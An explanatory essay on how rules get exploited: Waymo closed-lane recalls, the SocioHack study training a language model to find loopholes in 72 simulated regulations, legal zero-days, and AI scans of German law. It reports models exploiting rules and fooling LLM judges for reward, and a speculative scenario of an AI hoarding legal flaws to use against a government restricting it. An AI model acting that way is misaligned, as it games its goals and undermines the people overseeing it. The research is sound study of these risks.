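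The law is clear that a line of cones across a lane closes it to traffic. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six occasions in April 2026 when Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. On 18 May, seven more Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. Waymo attributed this to the software failing to recognise the zone, giving too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. By the end of June, Waymo had updated the software to recognise construction zones better and give them higher priority.

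Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo's cars entered closed lanes eight more times. Waymo released another update on 6 November, but three days later three of its cars drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the official description of the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which suggests that the fault was mainly in perception.

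Within a day or so, another Waymo car encountered a traffic break, in which highway patrol cars hold back all the lanes behind them, and tried to pass them on the shoulder. The software may have mistaken the patrol cars for slow traffic, or it may have recognised them but given too much priority to moving forward.

All of these were breaches of traffic law rather than exploits of gaps in it, and more precise laws would not have prevented them. They were caused by faults in the companion rules Waymo had written for itself, errors in what the software detected, or, in one case, a remote worker's wrong answer.

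KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets. It also recalled all 4,488 of its cars twice, once over closed lanes and once because they did not always stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo had already fixed the second fault with new software. It has no fix yet for the closed lanes, so its cars are staying off the freeway.

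## SocioHack: a language model trained inside 72 simulated rule systems

Researchers can test an AI on a smart contract by copying the contract and counting the money the AI takes, but they cannot copy patent law or the airline business in the same way. For *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), Liu, Mou and colleagues therefore built SocioHack, a collection of 72 simulated rule systems, and trained a language model inside them.

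SocioHack starts from the idea that regulations resemble the reward functions AI developers use in training. Both set out measurable outcomes, thresholds and exceptions, but state only part of what their writers want. A model that learns to exploit its reward might therefore learn to exploit a regulation if its reward depends on that regulation.

The rule systems, which the study calls environments, come in three sets:

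- **Historical (32).** These are real regulations with loopholes that somebody later closed. The researchers removed the patches and kept them as an answer key. One environment covers the American rule that lets company insiders sell shares under a plan made in advance. Others cover airline tickets, credit card rewards and the salary cap in professional basketball.
- **Synthetic (20).** A language model wrote new rule systems around types of loophole known from the literature, following an example written by a person. People then checked that each loophole was possible to find but not obvious.
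- **Fictional (20).** These are the synthetic environments moved to invented worlds, with new names and places but the same structure.

### From a plan to a score

The model trained was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small open model. It was given the text of the regulation, its own role, the scoring rules and any patches added so far. It was instructed to score highly, with no mention of loopholes. It was not given the answer key, the list of actions the simulation recognised, or the rules that determined each action's effects.

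In each round the model wrote six plans in ordinary prose. A second language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, acted as the simulator and processed each plan in three steps:

1. Match the plan to actions on the hidden list.
2. Work out the consequences of those actions from the hidden rules.
3. Turn the consequences into a score. In the airline environment, for example, a traveller gets one point for each dollar saved and 50 for arriving.

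A plan that broke a patch, or that made no sense, earned a reward of zero. Any other plan earned 1 if it beat the best score so far and 0.5 if it did not, plus a bonus between 0 and 1 for its rank within the group. Training made plans with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. Suppose the best score so far is 100, and the rank bonuses are evenly spaced:

| Plan | Score | Reward | Difference from the average (0.83) |
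|---|---|---|---|
| A | breaks a patch | 0 | −0.83 |
| B | breaks a patch | 0 | −0.83 |
| C | 60 | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | −0.33 |
| D | 90 | 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 | 0 |
| E | 120 | 1 + 0.67 = 1.67 | +0.83 |
| F | 150 | 1 + 1 = 2 | +1.17 |

Plan C might be perfectly proper conduct, but training makes it less likely because other plans scored more.

After each round, Gemini wrote a plain-language patch for every successful exploit and added it to the text the model would see next. Repeating a patched exploit would earn nothing, so the training kept rewarding the model for finding new loopholes, although nobody had told it to look for them. A standard run lasted ten rounds, or 60 plans, which is very little training.

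### What the training found

Liu and colleagues compared the trained model with three search methods that also used 60 plans per environment but left the model unchanged. Plain sampling generated all 60 plans at once and gave the model no new patches. Repeated prompting generated plans in rounds and gave the model the patches. Evolutionary search used a language model to combine and alter the most successful plans.

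SocioHack measured recall, the share of patches in the answer key for which at least one plan exploited the loophole. It also measured precision, the share of discovered strategies that matched a patch in the key.

| Search | Historical recall | Historical precision | Synthetic recall | Fictional recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 53.75% | 84.34% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting | 42.81% | 79.32% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
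| Evolutionary search | 53.44% | 78.73% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Training | 61.25% | 90.85% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

The key for the airline environment had ten patches, and the percentages for the historical environments are consistent with ten patches in each, or 320 in all. If that total is right, training recovered 196 patches and plain sampling recovered 172.

A single plan from the trained model matched nine of the ten airline patches. It recommended "hidden city" tickets, where a traveller books a cheaper flight that continues past their destination and gets off at the stopover. It also advised taking only hand luggage, comparing fuel surcharges and keeping frequent flyer numbers off unusual bookings. The advice about frequent flyer numbers is a way to avoid getting caught, so the plan is not purely an exploit in the sense used here. Across the historical set, the first successful strategy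 in each run already matched 44% of the patches on average. A plan that lists many tricks therefore scores higher on recall, and the recall figures do not mean that the model made 196 separate discoveries.

The evolutionary search shows how a high score can mislead. Its airline plan was based on the same hidden-city idea, but added made-up technology, such as "micro-entropy pulses", for hiding from the airline.

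Seeing the patches seems to have made the search harder. Repeated prompting recovered 11 percentage points less than plain sampling on the historical set and almost 10 points less on the fictional set. Training more than made up for this on the historical rules, but on the fictional ones plain sampling still beat it by 8.5 points. Liu and colleagues note that each fictional environment has one main planted loophole, which any search finds early, so training has less to add. That could explain why training gained little over plain sampling, but not why it did worse. Perhaps the patches steered the trained model away from the planted loophole after its first success, while plain sampling kept finding different ways to exploit it.

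The experiment is therefore good evidence that a modest language model can find loopholes when asked only for a high score. It is weaker evidence that training causes this, because the untrained model could already do most of it.

Training produced more strategies that matched nothing in the answer key. After the researchers removed near-duplicates, these made up 12.8% of the trained model's strategies on the historical set and about a third on the other two. Some may be new loopholes, but others may not work, since Gemini rated the trained model's strategies on the fictional set at only 1.9 out of 4 for feasibility.

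The kinds of loophole are more informative about codification. A language model sorted the strategies for the historical rules into ten categories, sometimes giving one strategy several labels. Of the 1,168 labels given to the trained model's strategies, half were for getting round a threshold, a quarter were for getting round a procedure, and only six were for ambiguous definitions. In a typical threshold exploit, an airline flew only nineteen-seat aircraft to benefit from lighter rules for planes with fewer than thirty seats.

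Repeated prompting had almost the same share of threshold exploits (51%), whereas plain sampling had 35%. The first two searches had access to the patches and plain sampling did not, which probably explains much of the difference. When a patch sets a new limit, the next plan can exploit it by staying under it. The simulation had no court to argue over what a word meant, so such arguments earned little. The low count for definitions therefore does not show that vague words are safe.

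### Drug patents, from 1984 to bills that have not passed

The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 made it easier for companies to sell generic versions of branded drugs in the United States. A generic maker can rely on the original clinical trials instead of repeating them. If it challenges a patent and the brand's owner promptly sues, the regulator generally has to wait 30 months before approving the generic, unless a court decides the case sooner. The delay gives the parties time to resolve whether the patent is valid before the generic goes on sale.

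The loophole was that a brand could list another patent during the delay and sue again. If keeping a generic off the market is worth $50 million a month to the brand, one delay is worth up to $1.5 billion, so a lawsuit is profitable even if the brand expects to lose it. Three lawsuits, each starting a new delay as the last one ended, could keep the generic off the market for 90 months.

In the SocioHack run, the first patch closed this loophole by allowing only one delay. Congress had made the same change in 2003.

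A brand-name drugmaker can also pay its challenger to give up. If the generic maker would earn $10 million a month by selling its copy, the brand-name company can offer it $15 million a month to stay off the market. Both companies make more money than they would by competing, and patients pay higher prices. The next patches in the run limited how long such settlements could delay a generic and how much the brand-name company could pay. The Supreme Court ruled in *FTC v. Actavis* in 2013 that these payments can violate competition law.

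| Order in the run | What the patches did | Real counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| First | Allowed one 30-month delay | Act of Congress, 2003 |
| Next | Limited delays and payments in settlements | Supreme Court ruling, 2013 |
| Later | Limited total protection across versions of a drug, lawsuits per drug, and "product hopping" | Proposals in Congress |

Product hopping means moving patients to a slightly altered, newly patented version of a drug just before a copy of the old one goes on sale. According to Liu and colleagues, the bills against such practices had not become law as of 2026.

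The match is striking, but the order is weak evidence of foresight. Three groups of reforms can be arranged in only six ways, so a random order would be right one time in six. The match also comes from just one environment out of 32, and Liu and colleagues call the pattern a tendency rather than a guarantee. Gemini wrote the patches, and its training data may well have covered the real reforms, including the bills. Profit may also explain some of the order, since a search for high scores and a drug company's lawyers would both try the most lucrative loophole first.

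In the second row of the table, the real reform was a legal standard and SocioHack's counterpart was a list of limits, a difference that matters for codification. The court's 2013 decision applied general competition law, without any change to the Hatch-Waxman Act, and left judges to assess such deals case by case. In *Actavis* itself, the companies said the brand was paying for services such as promoting its drug to doctors, while the government argued that those services were worth little. A patch that banned "payments for delay" would not clearly cover a marketing contract, but a judge can ask what the marketing was worth. SocioHack used limits because it had no way to represent a judge's assessment.

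### Heavier penalties and a hundred rounds of patches

Liu and colleagues tested whether harsher penalties would stop the model from finding loopholes, multiplying the penalties in every historical environment by up to 20. In the social media environment, a user earned a point per thousand views but originally lost 10 points if the platform removed a post and 100 if it suspended the account. The largest multiplier raised the penalty for a suspension to 2,000 points. The model took longer to find its first loophole, but it still recovered most of the historical ones.

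This makes sense, because the platform suspends accounts for breaches, and an exploit avoids the penalty whether the penalty is 100 points or 2,000. Heavier penalties may discourage plans that come close to a breach, which would explain the delay.

The researchers also changed the training settings, for instance by making the model's choices less random or by discouraging it from drifting far from its original behaviour. In three environments, average recall was 70% without these changes and at least 57% with them. Recall for the insider share-selling rule varied between 30% and 60% with no clear pattern, so small differences between individual runs mean little.

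To see whether patching would eventually work, they extended five of the runs from 10 rounds to 100:

| Environment | Loopholes found | Patches added | Round with the best score (counting from 0) | Plans that passed in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
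| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |

Loopholes kept accumulating over the 100 rounds, and Liu and colleagues conclude that patching did not converge on a stable set of rules. Many patches blocked the visible form of an exploit but left its mechanism in place. In the drug patent and credit card environments, later plans used the same underlying exploit, reworded to comply with the patches.

The last two columns qualify this conclusion. ThePrint's *AI has learnt a new trick* (2026) reports that in some cases the model kept finding ways round the rules after more than 100 rounds. But in four of the five environments, nothing the model wrote in the final round got through. Most of the best scores also came early, so later loopholes tended to be worth less. Patching seems to have removed the most profitable exploits and left a long series of minor ones.

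A pass rate of zero does not prove the patched rules were good, either. The model wrote only a few plans per round, and a different model might have found a gap this one missed. A long list of patches can also block honest conduct, as many of the smart contract patches did.

American controls on exports of AI chips to China have gone through the same cycle outside a simulation. According to *can we rely on law*, a LessWrong reply to the study, the government limited the speed of connections between chips in 2022, and Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to stay within the limit. The government tightened the rules in 2023, Nvidia responded with the H20, and in 2025 the government turned to licensing. A licensing system forbids whatever an official has not permitted, so a seller gains less from finding a gap in the rules. The essay acknowledges that licensing also stops people from doing harmless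 things that nobody has approved yet.

### How much a simulated society can show

The experiment relied on Gemini to score the plans, write the patches and identify which strategies matched the answer key. A model could score well by exploiting Gemini's mistakes instead of the regulation, and the results might look the same either way.

Liu and colleagues checked parts of this with human annotators. Two annotators judged 100 pairs of strategies and patches, and a third settled their disagreements. Gemini agreed with the final human answer on 93 pairs. It wrongly counted three strategies as exploits of a loophole when they did what the patch required, such as removing pre-ticked consent boxes, and it missed four real matches. Because the errors ran in both directions, they probably do not change the overall results much. The first two annotators disagreed on 17 pairs, which suggests the task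 was hard even for people.

A second test checked how accurately Gemini turned plans into actions. Eight people examined 64 plans, two to each plan, and accepted Gemini's reading in 89.8% of their judgements. Gemini had recorded at least one action for 46 of the plans, and both people accepted its reading for only 74% of these. The other 18 plans described legitimate conduct that matched nothing on the hidden list, so Gemini recorded no action. If the list covered exploits better than honest conduct, the model had few ways to earn points honestly, and the experiment overstates how readily a model would turn to exploits in a fairer setting.

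Finally, the researchers asked the model in training to predict which of two plans the simulator would score higher. It was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance, and mostly favoured whichever plan came first. They take this as evidence that the model was not targeting Gemini's preferences. This inference is weak, because training can shape behaviour without giving a model any ability to describe it, as with the robot vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards but could not have predicted anything about its sensors.

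*Which Loopholes Get Found* (2026) shows that the risk is real. It describes training a small model on maths problems, with language models judging its answers. The model learned to use patterns that the judges wrongly accepted, but only on hard problems, where a successful trick gained about 2.6 times as much advantage as on easy ones. SocioHack's patches make each environment harder as a run goes on, so the advantage gained by fooling the simulator might grow too. But ten rounds of six plans gave the model little opportunity to learn Gemini's weaknesses, so the concern applies more to the runs of 100 rounds.

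None of these human checks tested whether the simulated consequences were realistic, even though somebody had to decide in advance how likely a regulator was to notice a scheme and what would follow. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) argues that such simulations need validation and clear limits on what researchers claim from them. By that standard, SocioHack is better evidence of gaps in the wording of rules than of what would happen if somebody exploited those gaps.

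Memory could also explain the historical results, because people have written about hidden-city tickets and drug patent settlements for years, and Qwen had probably read some of it. The fictional set partly addresses this, because no article describes the laws of an invented world. The untrained model still recovered 60.60% of the patches there, so it can recover patches without having read about the particular law. But another language model wrote the fictional environments, and they reuse familiar types of loophole, so they do not show that an AI can find a type nobody has described before.

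Some evidence suggests that the model learned general methods. Liu and colleagues grouped 781 of the trained model's strategies into 167 patterns, and 23 of these appeared in unrelated areas of regulation. In another test, a model trained only on the historical rules beat models trained directly on the synthetic and fictional rules by more than 15 points. That figure comes from the best of several saved versions of the model, so it is probably somewhat high.

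The institutions in SocioHack could respond to a scheme only by adding a sentence to the rules. In reality, a judge can also refuse to recognise the scheme, as American courts do under the economic substance doctrine, and an official can reinterpret the existing text. The simulation did give rule-makers one advantage, because every patch arrived by the next round, whereas Congress took 19 years to stop drug companies from stacking delays.

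Nobody outside the team appears to have repeated the experiment. The team also trained four other open models, which recovered between 46.25% and 51.88% of the historical patches, so the ability is not limited to one model. But all four did worse than the original model had done with plain sampling, so these results don't show that training helped them. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025), a separate study, gave models a goal and an ambiguous instruction that conflicted with it, and also found that models can exploit the ambiguity. It tested single instructions rather than systems of regulation.

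Stronger models would probably find more. Wei Liu said the team used a relatively weak one because of the cost, ThePrint reports, and far more capable models were already available when the study appeared.

### Testing a bill before it passes

Liu and colleagues propose that governments use the same method on their own drafts. A ministry would build an environment from a bill, let a model search for ways to score highly in it, and fix the gaps before the bill became law. "Even before making regulations, we can use this approach as an audit", Yulan He, one of the researchers, said in remarks quoted by ThePrint. Shelter Check has a similar aim in tax law. The study also suggests a checklist for drafters of recurring weaknesses, including fragile thresholds, per-person or per-company limits, procedural delays and clauses that contradict each other.

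The results suggest that a ministry could start without training a model. Plain sampling recovered over half of the historical patches from 60 plans per regulation, which an official could generate in an afternoon with an ordinary language model. Experts would still have to check the output, which Liu and colleagues describe as hypotheses rather than legal advice. A strategy that matches no known loophole might be a valuable warning or a fantasy like the airline plan's "micro-entropy pulses", and experts could not tell which from the score alone.

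The researchers built the historical environments from regulations whose loopholes they already knew, so they could put the relevant actions on the hidden list. The drafters of a new bill do not know which actions people will think of, and the simulator cannot give a plan credit for using an action that nobody listed, such as the equivalent of a curved hockey stick. A ministry would therefore benefit from having people read the plans that score nothing as well as those that score highest.

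## Searches for unknown flaws in real legal systems

People had already found and closed the loopholes in SocioHack's historical rules. Real law also contains flaws that nobody has noticed, and some of them cause trouble as soon as somebody does. Sadler and Sherburn (2025), in *Legal Zero-Days*, name them after the zero-days of computer security, which are software flaws unknown to the developer, who has had zero days to fix them. By their definition, a legal zero-day meets five criteria:

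1. It is a new discovery about how a law works or how several laws interact.
2. It has immediate effects, without a lawsuit, a long legal process or an official's decision.
3. It comes from outside the legal system, so a disruptive new law or government order does not count.
4. It seriously disrupts government or some other part of society.
5. It takes weeks or months to repair, and officials cannot simply waive it.

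### Australia's accidental foreigners

Sadler and Sherburn's main precedent is Australian. Since 1901 the constitution has barred citizens of a foreign power from sitting in parliament, but who counts as a foreign citizen depends on the other country's law. In July 2017 a senator who had left New Zealand as a small child learned that he was still a citizen there, and resigned. Other members began looking into their family histories. The deputy prime minister, Barnaby Joyce, was born in Australia but was a New Zealand citizen through his father. He lost his seat, and the government temporarily lost its majority. By their count the disruption lasted about 18 months. Nobody could have found this flaw by reading the constitution alone, because the flaw also depended on foreign statutes and on where people's parents were born.

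Sadler and Sherburn think the crisis met all five criteria, though the second is doubtful. The senator resigned at once, but Joyce stayed in office until the High Court ruled against him that October. The fifth criterion is similarly doubtful in their New Zealand example. In 2013, New Zealand officials discovered that they had been administering oaths of office incorrectly, which invalidated many appointments, but Parliament took up an urgent bill to address the police oaths.

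These flaws also differ from the loopholes in earlier sections. The Australian politicians had unknowingly breached a rule rather than exploited a gap in it, and the discovery cast doubt on decisions that everyone had treated as valid. Someone could still use such a flaw deliberately, by keeping it secret and revealing it at an awkward moment. Sadler and Sherburn worry that an advanced AI could collect several and reveal them when a government tried to restrict it. That scenario is speculative, but the Australian case suggests that publishing a flaw might be enough to cast doubt on a government's decisions.

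### Nine planted flaws

To test whether AI could find flaws of this kind, Sadler and Sherburn asked volunteer lawyers to plant some in real legislation. Each lawyer chose a law they knew well, found a clause that much of the rest depended on, and made a change that looked harmless but stopped the law from working. Each of these puzzles took three to ten hours to write.

One puzzle narrowed the definitions in a technical statute. In a made-up example, a law requires every "food business" to keep meat cold and defines a food business as one that handles food for sale. An amendment changes the definition to "a business that sells food to the public". The new definition sounds reasonable, but slaughterhouses and warehouses no longer have to keep meat cold.

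The test had nine puzzles, from Australia, Britain, India and Brazil, according to Diakopoulos (2026), in *Legal Zero-Days as a Novel Security Risk for AI Agents*. Six models received the original law and the altered version, both shortened, and had to identify the serious flaw and explain why it mattered. They had no web search, partly because they could have used it to look up the real statute. The number of attempts in this table follows from nine puzzles and 10 or 30 runs of each:

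| Model | Attempts | Flaw found | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90 | 10.0% | ±13.5 |
| o3 | 90 | 6.7% | ±9.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 270 | 5.2% | ±5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 270 | 3.3% | ±3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 90 | 2.2% | ±3.4 |
| o4-mini | 270 | 1.9% | ±2.8 |

Every model's margin of error is larger than its score, so the ranking means little. Four of the nine puzzles were not solved by any model, and detection rates for the other five ranged from 3% to 30%. If those rates are averages over the six models, the easiest puzzle accounts for about two-thirds of the average score.

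Sadler and Sherburn write that the models did far worse than human experts would, but they report no scores for human lawyers. The altered definitions were meant to look unremarkable even to lawyers with a little knowledge of the field, so many lawyers might have missed them too. Each puzzle also had only one accepted answer, so a model that found a genuine flaw in the original statute would have received no credit.

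### Missing citations in German regulations

Ringe and Folkerts (2026), in *Legal exploits may emerge at scale*, report using language models to find "a substantial number of vulnerabilities" in the German legal system that, to their knowledge, nobody had recorded before. They published only flaws that they believe nobody could use to cause serious harm. Schneier presented the work in November 2026 as a demonstration of what he had described in 2021, "still in its early stages, but definitely something that's coming".

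The case study concerns regulations that the German government issues under powers parliament has granted it by statute. Article 80 of the constitution requires each regulation to cite the provision that grants the power. Any part of a regulation that goes beyond the cited provisions is void.

One of their examples is the Occupational Diseases Regulation, which lists the illnesses that count as work-related for accident insurance. A council of medical experts advises the government on additions. In July 2026 the government amended the regulation to make the council's working papers confidential, even after its deliberations end. The power to regulate the council's status and organisation is in subsection (1a) of the relevant section of the Social Code. The amendment cites only subsection (1), which is about the list of diseases. The confidentiality rule may therefore be void, and somebody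 who wanted the papers could argue that it does not bind them. (Other secrecy rules might still protect some of the papers.)

Anyone can check this by comparing three public texts, but nobody outside the project appears to have published an assessment of the findings. A German court might disagree and decide that citing subsection (1) was enough, because subsection (1a) requires the government to put the details "in the regulation under subsection 1".

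A missing citation can have serious consequences. In April 2020 Germany lowered the threshold for a one-month driving ban in towns from 31 to 21 km/h over the speed limit, but the regulation did not cite the provision that authorised driving bans. After lawyers noticed, the states went back to the old rules that July. The ministry could have fixed the text by adding the citation, but this needed approval from the upper house, where the states are represented, and politicians reopened the argument about the bans themselves. The replacement took effect in November 2021, with higher fines but without the stricter bans.

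### Why the results differ so much

The model trained in SocioHack recovered 61% of the known patches to its historical rules, while the best score on the nine puzzles was 10%. Much of this gap comes from different counting methods. SocioHack counted a loophole as found if any of 60 plans exploited it, whereas Sadler and Sherburn reported the success rate per attempt. Their six models together made 120 attempts at each puzzle and solved five of the nine at least once, which is 56% by SocioHack's method.

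A model that finds a flaw in 3% of attempts has a 95% chance of finding it at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.97<sup>100</sup>). Claude Opus 4 cost roughly $1 per attempt, so 100 attempts would cost only about $100. But the user would then have to work out which of the 100 answers is right.

The age of the models does not explain the difference between these two tests, because SocioHack used a small model of about the same generation. But that model's training data probably included some of the historical loopholes, whereas the lawyers invented the puzzle flaws for the test.

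Model age may matter more for the German search, which came 14 months after the puzzles. Tools may matter too. Diakopoulos assumes that any model would do much better on the puzzles if it could read legal commentary online. But the German project's biggest advantage was probably its freedom to choose targets. A puzzle contains one flaw that a lawyer has carefully hidden, while someone searching real law can pick a simple kind of mistake and look for it everywhere. If 1% of Germany's roughly 3,000 federal regulations lack a necessary citation, a model that notices a tenth of those will still find three.

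A model that misses nearly all flaws can therefore still find many. No complete list of natural flaws exists, so nobody can say what share of them the German search found. Running current models on the nine puzzles would better measure how much models have improved.

### What courts can absorb

Ringe and Folkerts acknowledge that courts neutralize most exploits through interpretation. Anti-avoidance rules let tax courts do this, and judges have other methods for other flaws. English courts can add missing words to a statute to correct an obvious drafting mistake if they are sure what Parliament meant. In many common-law countries, courts uphold what officials did before anyone discovered a defect in their appointment, so a police officer's arrests can remain valid even if the officer's oath was wrongly sworn.

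In 1985 the Supreme Court of Canada dealt with a flaw that made nearly all of Manitoba's statutes invalid. The province had to enact them in both English and French, but had used only English since 1890. The court declared the statutes invalid but kept them in force for as long as the province needed to translate them.

Courts sometimes refuse to save a flawed law because they put certainty first. In the Australian case, government lawyers argued that the constitution should not disqualify people who had not known about their foreign citizenship. The High Court rejected this, partly because eligibility would then have depended on proving what a politician knew. German judges also have little room to make exceptions under Article 80, since a court that excused every missing citation would in effect abolish the requirement.

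A ruling can also come too late. In September 2024 the British government mistakenly released 37 prisoners under an early-release scheme because their offences were recorded under a repealed law that the scheme's list of exclusions did not mention. The authorities could send them back to prison, but no judge could undo anything they did while free.

Volume is a different problem, because courts decide one case at a time. If a court can handle *C* cases a year and receives *N* new ones, the standard formula for a simple queue gives an average time from filing to decision of 1 / (*C* − *N*) years. If *C* is 1,000, a case takes under four days when 900 arrive each year and about five weeks when 990 arrive. At 1,000 or more, the backlog grows without limit. Real cases take much longer, but a small increase can overwhelm a busy court in the same way. A single ruling can settle every case that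 uses the same exploit, so the danger comes from many different exploits.

### Regulators against the regulated

A government has strong defensive advantages if it uses them. It decides when a bill becomes law, so it can spend months testing a draft in private. It can afford more computing power than most of the companies it regulates, and might secure early access to the best models. It also controls how disputes are handled and can, for instance, set up a specialist tribunal for urgent cases.

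People and companies subject to a law can start using a new model the week it comes out, while a ministry is still deciding whether its staff can use it. They can study the published law and plan their response in private, and they need only one good loophole.

Some arithmetic shows how much that last advantage is worth. Suppose a bill has *n* flaws. The ministry finds and fixes each one with probability *d*, and companies later find each remaining flaw with probability *a*. The chance that the companies find at least one is

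1 − (1 − *a*(1 − *d*))<sup>*n*</sup>.

If a bill has 20 flaws, the ministry has a 90% chance of catching each one and companies have a 50% chance of finding each of the rest, the chance that companies find at least one flaw that the ministry missed is 64%. It falls to 23% if the bill has only five flaws, and to about 10% if it has 20 but the ministry has a 99% chance of catching each one. The formula treats the two searches as independent. The chance is lower if both sides use the same model, because the companies will tend to miss the flaws that the ministry missed, and higher if the companies get a better model a few months after the bill passes.

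The ministry can therefore protect a new law from exploitation if it searches thoroughly for flaws and keeps up with better models. Old law is harder to protect, since many rules work only because getting round them would take more lawyers' time than it was worth. Cheap legal advice removes that protection from all of these rules at once.

Laws on AI pose a particular problem because the companies they regulate also build the tools that search for loopholes. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes strategies that firms might use to get around the European Union's AI Act. It also cites earlier critics of two of the Act's features. One lets companies judge for themselves whether some systems are exempt from the stricter rules. The other relies on how much computing power is used to train a model, which a company can adjust.

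### Shapiro's logic tools

During a lecture on model checkers, Shapiro came to see them as the future of law, and he has since worked on putting that idea into practice. In *A Logician and Lawyer walk into a Classroom*, Shapiro and Piskac (2023) announced a project on using formal methods "to exploit legal code". The training materials for lawyers in *Scott Shapiro Interview* describe his company, which applies the same methods to compliance.

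The company translates American rules on employee benefits into formal logic. These rules determine, for example, whether an employer may reimburse a medical expense from money the employee set aside before tax. Office staff answer such questions every day without a lawyer. A theorem prover works out what follows from the rules, and the system uses the results to produce the shortest series of questions that will settle the case. It also lists the rules it used, so somebody can check the answer.

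The same program can help people comply with rules or exploit them. A compliance officer knows the facts and uses the program to check whether the desired outcome follows from them under the rules. Someone looking for a loophole starts with the desired outcome and uses the program to find which facts would produce it under the same rules. Shapiro considers this dual use inevitable.

His example of exploitation is the American clothing company J.Crew. In 2016 its loan agreement let it transfer a limited amount of assets to certain foreign subsidiaries. Another clause let those subsidiaries pass those assets on to companies beyond the lenders' reach. J.Crew combined the two clauses to move most of its valuable trademark out of the security for the loan. A model checker could have found this route before the lenders signed, if somebody had set it to check that the trademark always remained security.

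Shapiro does not recommend the method for all law. He warns that forcing negligence, due process and undue influence over a will into logic would create a false appearance of precision, because these concepts have open texture. He thinks language models suit areas where the answer depends on patterns in earlier cases, as in much of securities law, though lawyers would still have to check the results.

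New Law Order's *Law as Code & the AI Power Shift* (2026), a podcast interview with him, points out that accepting a program's answer starts to resemble an appeal to authority if its logic is correct but no human can follow it. This matters most when the program reports that a bill has no loophole of a certain kind, because the proof might run to thousands of pages and legislators would have to take it on trust. A loophole that the program finds is easier to check. For example, a lawyer can check J.Crew's two steps without knowing how the program found them.

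### Scanning the law

Diakopoulos wants governments to scan existing law and new bills with language models. Ringe and Folkerts suggest that lawmakers use advanced AI to make legislation more robust.

Scanning existing law for flaws creates a secrecy problem. A software company can often prepare a fix before anyone announces the flaw, but a legislature debates its fixes in public, so the bill itself may reveal the flaw. Ringe and Folkerts could withhold the flaws they thought dangerous, but a government that scanned all its law would have to keep a long list of flaws secret, possibly for years, while it fixed them.

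Bills are safer to scan than existing laws, because nobody can exploit a law that is not yet in force. The main drawback is false alarms, which Sadler and Sherburn's scores do not measure. Suppose a bill has 300 clauses, two of which are flawed, and a model flags half of the flawed clauses and 10% of the sound ones. Experts then examine about 31 clauses instead of 300 and find one of the two flaws. The other is among the roughly 269 clauses that the model did not flag.

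## What the cases have in common and where they differ

A government that scanned its rules for loopholes would have much more success with a school admissions procedure than with a tax code. The table shows why by comparing how easily a machine can search for exploits, how much an exploiter gains and whether anyone can undo the exploit.

| Case | Can a computer read the facts? | Are the possible actions a closed set? | Is the purpose a checkable property? | How fast is feedback? | What does an exploit pay? | Who can reverse it? |
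|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart contracts | Yes, except facts outside the ledger | Yes, but with endless combinations | Partly, e.g. "nobody withdraws more than their share" | Seconds | Over $100 million in the largest case here | Usually nobody |
| School places and elections | Rankings yes, sincerity no | Yes, apart from false addresses and side deals | Yes: lying never helps | One admissions round or election | A better school or a preferred winner | The organiser, usually only for next time |
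| Benefits and tax calculations | Often, but some are missing | Mostly: entries on a form | Only agreement with the statute | Seconds from the program, months from an appeal | A bigger payment or a smaller bill | Officials, tribunals and courts |
| Tax law | Amounts yes, motives no | No | Rarely | Years | Millions, or billions for multinationals | Courts |
| Price-fixing law | Prices yes, costs often not | For a pricing program, yes | Partly, as low regret | As soon as customers buy | About 50% more profit in the simulated market | Nobody, unless there was an agreement |
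| Traffic law | Only through sensors | No | Partly, e.g. a safe gap | Seconds for progress, years for crash statistics | A little time | Regulators can stop the cars, but nobody can undo a crash |
| SocioHack | Yes, in a simulated world | Yes, but hidden from the model | No, a score replaces it | One round | Points | The simulator, with a patch |
| Whole legal systems | Texts yes, other facts often not | No | Rarely, apart from formal duties such as citing a power | Months or years | Delay, disruption or escape from a duty | Courts and legislatures |

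Smart contracts are the most exposed because the facts are readable, feedback is fast, payoffs are large and hardly anybody can reverse the result. School admissions are just as codified, but each exploit gains little and the designers could prove that lying never helps. Price-fixing law comes closest to smart contracts, since a pricing program learns from every sale and no authority can undo high prices that sellers reach without an agreement. Tax exploits can pay more than exploits of smart contracts or price-fixing law, but they pay more slowly, and a court can take the gain away.

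### Why some law is predictable enough for a computer

*The Variable Determinacy Thesis* (2011), by the American law professor Harry Surden, explains why computers can handle some areas of law and not others. It calls a legal outcome determinate if people can predict it fairly reliably before an official decides. Officials may have to choose which rules apply, what a word means, whether to make an exception and whether to reopen a decision, and each choice makes the outcome harder to predict. A computer can reach the official's answer where explicit rules, words with narrow meanings or habits of restraint leave the official few choices.

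Surden's example is American income tax software, which applies coded rules to the facts a user types in and produces returns that the IRS routinely accepts. Constitutional law is at the other extreme. In one study, experts correctly predicted only 59% of Supreme Court decisions, while a statistical model correctly predicted 75%. A court's decisions may therefore follow patterns that a computer can learn even when the legal rules don't settle them.

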